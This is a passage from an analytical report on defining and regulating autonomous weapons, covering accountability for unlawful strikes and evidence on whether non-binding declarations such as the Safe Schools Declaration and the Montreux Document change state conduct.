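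A definition can also exclude accepted defensive weapons without excluding almost everything else. In 2017 Norway excluded highly automatic weapons that were already in use and worked within tight limits of space and time. That definition would leave out Phalanx, which protects one ship for a short period, but might cover a munition that searches a province for a day. Norway did not specify how tight the limits had to be, and armed forces would argue about that, but they would at least be arguing about the area and duration of an attack, which affect the risk to civilians, rather than about whether a machine understands its orders.

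### Defining a weapon without banning it

The usual reply to supporters of a narrow definition is that governments can define autonomous weapons broadly and then decide separately which ones to ban. The physicist Mark Gubrud, an early advocate of this approach, proposed calling a system autonomous whenever it operates without further human intervention, then listing the accepted kinds and exempting or restricting them (Gubrud 2015). Governments could keep automatic defences if people supervised them, their range was limited and they could not fire back at the attacker by themselves. Weapons that search for targets would be banned or strictly limited.

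Gubrud was reacting to the American category of semi-autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had put the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile in that category, although the missile could search for an enemy fleet and identify one ship among several without human contact. Gubrud thought the missile clearly made a decision when it judged whether a ship was the right one. Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the 2012 directive, and the defence scholar Michael Horowitz preferred to keep the word "decision" for people. They pointed out that a German Second World War torpedo could home in on the noise of a ship's propeller. If that torpedo was autonomous, they argued, the whole debate was "a lot of fuss for nothing".

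This is a good argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but Gubrud had not proposed that. Putting an old torpedo and a new missile in the same category does not imply that they are equally dangerous.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has the clearest current version of this approach. In a working paper for the GGE's last session, the ICRC (2026) kept its broad scope and asked for two specific rules. One would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The other would limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would exclude a house that becomes a target because soldiers are using it. In a December post on its law and policy blog, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), the ICRC again called for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

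These rules work fairly well on the four systems that the Red Cross definition clearly covers. Phalanx could still shoot down missiles, and Harpy could still attack military radars. The mine would be lawful under the second rule if its makers could limit it to warships and submarines. Using the Kargu-2 to hunt retreating soldiers would be illegal. The Red Cross definition can therefore cover weapons that armies have, while the rules allow accepted defences and prohibit an objectionable use, as supporters of a narrow definition want. One flaw is that a Kargu-2 attack on the soldiers' trucks might be lawful even though it would kill the people inside.

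The American directive also shows that a broad definition need not make militaries give up accepted weapons. It has classed weapons like Phalanx as autonomous since 2012, and the navy has kept Phalanx.

Governments still have reasons to be wary of a broad definition. Covered weapons usually carry some duties, such as testing or training, and a later government or conference could turn a restriction into a ban. Negotiators also have to agree on exemptions, and each armed force will want one for its own weapons. In Geneva, governments accepted a broad description and then weakened many of the rules attached to it. A broad definition therefore does not guarantee restraint, though it makes the exemptions visible.

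The reply is weakest for short political declarations. A treaty can have a broad scope clause and separate lists of prohibitions and restrictions. But when a minister promises only that a country will never have "fully autonomous weapons", that phrase determines both what the promise is about and what it forbids. If the definition of the phrase covers none of the six systems, the promise doesn't restrict them at all. A narrow definition does much less harm in a text that also regulates the systems outside it, as France proposed from 2021.

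### Software that no definition reaches

Even the broad definitions leave out targeting software. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that the GGE's draft characterisation would not cover AI systems that inform targeting decisions, "as Israel has reportedly done in Gaza". Under the adopted text, coverage still depends on whether a person intervenes.

The omission produces odd results. All three broad definitions cover a Harpy that searches an empty stretch of desert and destroys a military radar. None of the six definitions covers a program that lists a hundred houses in a city as possible targets if an officer approves each one after a few seconds. A mistake in the program's data could kill far more civilians than the Harpy strike, and the officer may have no practical way to notice it.

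It would be difficult to fix this by extending the definition of a weapon. Many things help an armed force choose targets, including satellites, maps and telephone records, but few of them are weapons in any ordinary sense. A definition that covered them all would be of little use for deciding which weapons to restrict. Sari also separates weapons from targeting aids because the legal rules on weapons apply to things that directly cause injury or damage.

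The Geneva wording may still cover some software. EJIL: Talk! points out that the phrase "operating together" is looser than the earlier drafts' "functionally integrated", and that whether the text applies depends on what a combination can do. If nobody intervenes in an attack by a network of sensors, software and missiles, the software could count as part of an autonomous weapon, and a state might then have to include it in a legal review. The chair thought the new phrase meant the same as the old one, so governments may not have intended this result.

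That would still leave out the case of the officer who approves a hundred houses as targets. Sari suggests that "selection" should mean the whole process of narrowing down possible targets, not only the final approval. A government would then find it harder to claim that a person selected the target merely by pressing a button at the end. It could still reply that pressing the button was a human intervention, and that the software did not attack anything.

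More practically, Gubrud proposed separate standards for systems that need only a person's "go". He called these systems "nearly autonomous" because their makers could easily remove that last step. The standards would require an identifiable operator to take a deliberate action for each decision to attack, and an encrypted record of the decision and the data behind it. They would suit targeting software too, though they could not by themselves make the officer spend longer on each house.

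## What the declarations require on accountability, and whether such texts change conduct

Suppose an officer approves a house from a software-generated list, and the strike kills a family that had nothing to do with the war. Somebody should have to answer for that, whether or not any definition covers the software. Governments agree on this more easily than on definitions, and most of their texts on autonomous weapons and military AI include something about accountability. (The West African communiqué of 2024 is an exception.)

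The Geneva entry in the table comes from the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, which states had agreed to only provisionally. It does not include the chair's September 2026 changes.

| Text | Who must answer | For what | "Must" or "should" | Investigation, reporting or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers' declaration, 2019, with the eleven principles | Humans, within a chain of command | Developing, deploying and using the weapons | "Must" | Legal review of new weapons |
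| Belén communiqué, 2023 | Individuals and states | Use of autonomous weapons | Neither; human control is "paramount" | Left to a future treaty |
| American declaration, November 2023 | A human chain of command | Military use of AI | "Needs to"; "should" for the ten measures | Legal reviews, internal audits, some public information |
| Paris Declaration, 2025 | Humans | Developing, deploying and using military AI | Neither; signatories promise it | None in the central pledge |
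| A Coruña text, 2026 | States and individuals | Acts and omissions | Neither; mostly recommendations | Audit trails, incident reports, reviews after operations |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | States, parties to a conflict and individuals | Decisions about autonomous weapons | "Must" for accountability and investigations; "should" for training | Internal investigation and reporting of possible violations |

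In a non-binding text, "must" mostly signals that the drafters thought they were restating existing law. The U.S. State Department text says, a little oddly, that "military use of AI capabilities needs to be accountable". Only people and governments can be accountable, and the sentence identifies nobody more specific than a chain of command.

The Geneva draft had the strongest requirements on investigations, but they had two large limits. The investigation mechanisms are "internal", so each state investigates its own forces and need not show anyone the result. They also cover only incidents that may have broken humanitarian law, whereas air accident investigators examine a crash whether or not anyone broke a rule. If a weapon's software chooses the wrong building and military lawyers quickly decide that the crew acted lawfully, nobody has to find out why the software chose it.

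### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow's philosophy paper *Killer Robots* (2007) gives the best-known argument that accountability may be impossible for some of these weapons. Sparrow thought that an army fights justly only if somebody can fairly be blamed when a weapon kills the wrong people. He considered blaming the programmers, the commander or the machine itself. The programmers may have warned the army about the machine's limits, and they cannot predict every choice of a machine that learns. The commander did not choose the target. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it for its choice of target would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong, and compared it to using child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control but are not responsible enough to blame.

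Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic made a legal version of the argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015). They examined criminal law and civil lawsuits and found serious obstacles to accountability in both.

Sparrow's argument is strongest for a machine that learns and sets its own course. It is weaker for a munition that compares signals with a fixed library, because a commander can know in advance roughly what it will do, though even that munition can leave a gap in accountability.

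### Who answers for one unlawful strike

Suppose a commander orders a day-long search for enemy radars across a whole province, using an attack munition with no radio link. An operator enters the order and launches the munition. Five hours later it dives at a weather station, whose radar resembles the target profile stored in the munition, and kills three technicians. The station is on public maps, but nobody checked them. Humanitarian law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, so the strike is unlawful even though nobody wanted to hit the station.

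The commander is the obvious person to blame, but probably not a war criminal. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks at civilians or civilian objects, and this commander meant to destroy enemy radars. Some international courts have accepted recklessness as enough, and the commander might meet that standard after reading a test report warning that the munition confuses the two kinds of radar. Failing to check a map is closer to negligence, which a military court could punish as a breach of duty.

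Defenders of the existing law often point to command responsibility, the doctrine that a superior is liable for subordinates' crimes if the superior knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch replied in 2015 that the doctrine requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a machine cannot commit one because it has no intentions. This is correct, but the munition is a weapon, not a subordinate, so what matters is the commander's own decision to use it. Command responsibility still applies to the people involved. If the operator knew about the station and launched anyway, and the commander knew this and took no action, the commander could be liable.

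Once a report on the first mistake shows that the munition attacks weather radars, a commander who sends it over another weather station can no longer claim not to have known about the risk. The gap therefore narrows only when armed forces investigate incidents and circulate the results.

The operator had no way to stop the attack and was following an order that did not look unlawful. An operator with a radio link and an abort button might share the blame, though not much of it if the picture of the station appeared for only two seconds.

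The developer probably committed no crime if the company reported its test results honestly. If it hid them, prosecutors could consider fraud or a more serious charge. The Geneva draft also called on states to suppress violations by anyone under their jurisdiction, which could include a company. But the technicians' families would find it hard to sue. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2015 that American law shields the government from most lawsuits over combat, and often contractors that built a weapon to the government's specifications.

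The state is the easiest to hold responsible, at least in theory. International law treats what the armed forces do as the state's own conduct, and a state can owe compensation even if nobody intended the harm. A state cannot escape responsibility by hiring a company to fly the munition. *Current international efforts to regulate private military and security companies*, published by ICoCA, the association that oversees an industry code of conduct, explains that states remain responsible for private contractors whose acts are attributable to them. But usually only another government can bring the claim, few courts have jurisdiction, and taxpayers bear the cost. State responsibility might compensate the families without any consequences for the people who made the decisions, so it does not meet Sparrow's demand for a person to blame.

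Much of this gap exists with ordinary weapons too. A pilot who honestly mistakes a weather station for a military radar is not usually a war criminal. Autonomous weapons could widen the gap, because more deaths would result from design choices and broad orders rather than from one person's decision about one target.

### "Cannot be transferred to machines"

Several of the texts include a statement that responsibility cannot pass to machines. This excludes only the machine, which would not have been prosecuted anyway, so everyone involved in the strike could agree with it and still blame somebody else. The commander could blame the officials who approved the munition for searches of whole provinces. The officials could say that they relied on the company's tests, and the company could say that it had recommended small areas in its manual. The government could call the strike an accident.

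Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the GGE that March, welcomed the sentence but argued that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This claim is too strong for states, which can owe compensation for weapons that nobody controlled, but it is a good point about individuals. A commander who allowed a weapon to search one mapped valley for ten minutes would have few excuses for overlooking a weather station there.

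Limits on area and time help with accountability as well as safety. Recording before the launch who set those limits and who checked the area for civilian objects would also help. France has proposed something similar, but most declarations leave the chain of command to work this out afterwards.

### Soldiers in schools

Whether a better clause would change anything depends partly on whether governments act on non-binding texts at all. Three older ones provide some evidence, but it is hard to interpret because governments tend to endorse texts they already find easy to follow. If endorsing states behave better than others, the text may have had no effect.

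The Safe Schools Declaration of 2015 is a call for states to protect education in wartime, including by keeping soldiers out of schools. States that endorse it also commit to collecting data on attacks and to investigating and prosecuting war crimes that involve education, according to *The Safe Schools Declaration* by the Global Coalition to Protect Education from Attack (GCPEA). GCPEA promotes the declaration and produces most of the data about it. Its latest global survey, *Education under Attack 2026* (Bachta and Pearce, 2026), counted 123 endorsing states by February 2026.

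Several armed forces have changed their rules. GCPEA's *Practical Impact of the Safe Schools Declaration* (2022) lists new protections for schools in the military manuals of Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand and Switzerland, as well as a 2017 Sudanese order that banned the military use of schools. But Denmark published its manual in September 2016 and did not endorse the declaration until May 2017, so endorsement cannot have caused the Danish change. The declaration's guidelines could still have influenced it, because they had circulated in draft since 2013.

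The Central African Republic is a better example. After the country endorsed the declaration, the UN peacekeeping mission there issued a directive that copied much of the guidelines. Peacekeepers followed it by leaving schools they had occupied, and on one occasion they turned down the offer of another.

GCPEA also looked at 13 countries that endorsed in 2015 or 2016 and had at least one reported case of military use of a school. Their combined total of reported cases fell from at least 180 in 2015 to about 70 in 2020, but the number clearly fell in only five of the 13. It rose in two, stayed about the same in two, and was too small in the other four to show a trend. GCPEA did not compare them with similar countries that had not endorsed, so a lull in a few wars could explain the drop.

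But the figures have since risen. Bachta and Pearce found 1,912 cases of military use in 2024 and 2025, up from about 1,000 in the previous two years. Human Rights Watch's *Global Surge in Attacks on Education Continues Rising More Than 40 Percent* (2026) names the Democratic Republic of Congo among the countries particularly affected. The country endorsed the declaration in 2016 and was one of GCPEA's five successes.

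This does not show that the declaration failed. The newer figures include armed groups, which do not endorse declarations, and Bachta and Pearce attribute some increases in attacks on education to better reporting. But supporters who credit the declaration with the fall cannot blame the rise entirely on worse wars. There is good evidence that the declaration changed some military rules and a little that it changed what soldiers did, but its effect on the total is unknown.

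### Private military companies

The Montreux Document of 2008 restates what international law requires of states that deal with private military companies, and adds good practices such as licensing and training. It started with 17 states and had 61 by December 2025, along with the EU, NATO and the OSCE, according to the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers (2025).

In *The Montreux Document is more relevant today*, an interview published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs for the document's fifteenth anniversary, Swiss officials said that 46 of the 59 states then participating had a specific law on private military and security companies. They did not say how many of those laws were older than the document or would have been passed without it. Switzerland's own law, which took effect in 2015, draws heavily on the document's good practices and requires companies to declare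 planned services abroad in advance. Companies had done so more than 2,500 times by the time of the interview.

However, a scandal also helped bring about the law. In 2010 Aegis Defence Services, a British company working for the Pentagon in Iraq and Afghanistan, set up an office in Switzerland, which had no federal rules for such companies. The officials acknowledge that the resulting debate gave the law an additional push. Politicians seem to have wanted a law because of Aegis and to have drawn on the Montreux Document for its content.

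Supporters also cite DCAF's *Joining the Montreux Document reduces the incidence of violence against civilians* (2022), which reports a 72% decrease in such violence where governments involved in the Montreux process hired private forces. DCAF, a Geneva research centre, runs the secretariat of the document's forum. The figure comes from Penel and Petersohn's *Commercial Military Actors and Civilian Victimization*, which analysed deliberate killings of civilians in countries that had experienced civil war.

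Penel and Petersohn's data do not support DCAF's title, for several reasons:

- The data end in 2011, only three years after states signed the document. To get a longer period, Penel and Petersohn treated the 17 founding signatories as committed from 2005, when discussions began. Much of the "effect" therefore comes from before the document existed.
- They use membership as a sign that a government was already satisfied with international rules. This is a reasonable way to test their theory about which governments comply, but it assumes the very selection that someone measuring the document's effect would need to rule out.
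- The 72% seems to be a change over time within one group, and not a gap between signatories and everyone else. By their coefficients, hiring by future signatories before 2005 went with about two and a half times as much violence as in the comparison cases, and hiring after 2005 with about a third less. The drop from the first level to the second is roughly 72%.
- Their model has no separate term for a general change after 2005, so a decline in violence everywhere could look like a result of the signatories' commitment.

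The Swiss officials went further and said the study had found an effect of "national implementation". Penel and Petersohn measured only which states signed first, not implementation. They also found that companies from democracies were less associated with violence, which suggests that domestic law and courts matter.

Other assessments are less positive. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Shadow Report Launch* describes "significant and ongoing challenges" in participating states after five years. *Addressing risks to human rights and the rule of law* (Orlando, 2025), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, still found international regulation insufficient and cited numerous war crimes by Russia's Wagner Group.

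The selection problem is even clearer in the private security industry's code of conduct, which grew out of the Montreux Document in 2010. *Private military and security companies in conflict zones*, from the German university RPTU, argues that the code mostly sorts companies instead of regulating them, because it attracts those that already present themselves as defensive and law-abiding. The Paris Declaration may well sort governments in the same way.

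### Bombs and shells in towns

In November 2022, 83 states adopted the declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, according to the Government of Ireland's *Protecting Civilians in Urban Warfare*. Three years later, 89 states had adopted it. Boillot (2025), in *An Assessment of Implementation of the Political Declaration on Explosive Weapons*, asked them what they had done to implement it, and 32 replied. The states that replied are probably the more active ones, so the results may overstate what the group as a whole has done.

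Even so, Boillot found that concrete changes "remain limited". Most governments had circulated the text and appointed a contact person, usually in the foreign ministry, while defence ministries were often barely involved. Many cited their existing rules as proof that they were implementing it. Japan saw no need for further review, and the United States considered the content already part of its practice. This finding is fairly credible because Boillot works for Article 36, which campaigns on the issue and would presumably have liked to report more change.

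Some states have made real changes. Switzerland adopted a policy of avoiding explosive weapons with wide-area effects in towns unless its forces take enough steps to limit the harm, and then rewrote its rules for the 81mm mortar. New Zealand now considers the declaration when it decides on arms exports. The Netherlands has reformed more than most, but Boillot connects its reforms with civilian deaths in earlier operations, including a 2015 airstrike on Hawija in Iraq. A national scandal may have done more to bring about the Dutch reforms than an international text, as with Aegis in Switzerland.

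Nobody has yet measured whether the declaration has saved any civilians. The declaration does not formally require states to report on implementation, and Boillot found that few of them track civilian harm systematically. Explosive Weapons Monitor's *From commitment to practice* draws on cases involving endorsing states to argue that endorsement alone is not enough, because even precision-guided weapons cause severe civilian casualties in towns.

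### What the newer declarations have in common with these

The clearest changes came where the text gave military lawyers something specific to copy. Peacekeepers in the Central African Republic could turn the school guidelines into an order, and the Swiss could apply the word "avoid" to a particular mortar. The American declaration has a few such provisions, such as training crews not to trust a machine too readily. The Paris pledge has very little to copy, because an officer cannot put "completely outside human control" into a manual without first deciding what it means. The Geneva draft's limits on area, duration and types of target would be the most useful to copy, though each government would have to supply the numbers.

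The Safe Schools Declaration also had years of organised follow-up. Its supporters have held five international conferences, and in 2021 Norway started a network for governments to share experience (GCPEA, *Protecting Education in Conflict*, 2025). Minor (2021), in *The Safe Schools Declaration*, thought that among the most useful ways to get commitments implemented were exercises, toolkits, discussions and winning over ministries with conflicting priorities. The American declaration started well by this standard because a defence department was closely involved from the beginning, while the explosive weapons declaration often lacked such involvement. But the American declaration's meetings stopped in 2025, and support for the summits on military AI has fallen.

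None of the declarations on autonomous weapons has an equivalent of GCPEA, an outside body that publishes regular counts of the conduct in question. Such a body would be hard to set up because wreckage rarely shows whether a person or a program selected the target, whereas a neighbour can see soldiers in a classroom and a journalist can photograph a mortar crater. For example, it is disputed whether the Kargu-2 drone selected its own targets in Libya.

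The records that could settle such a dispute are in the weapon's software or on a military server. Audit trails like those in the A Coruña text would help an armed force investigate itself, but outsiders would still depend on that force to release them. Governments could more easily publish the largest search area and longest search time that their rules allow without a new approval. Outsiders could then compare countries and see whether the limits were getting looser, although the published limits would not prove what happened in any one attack.
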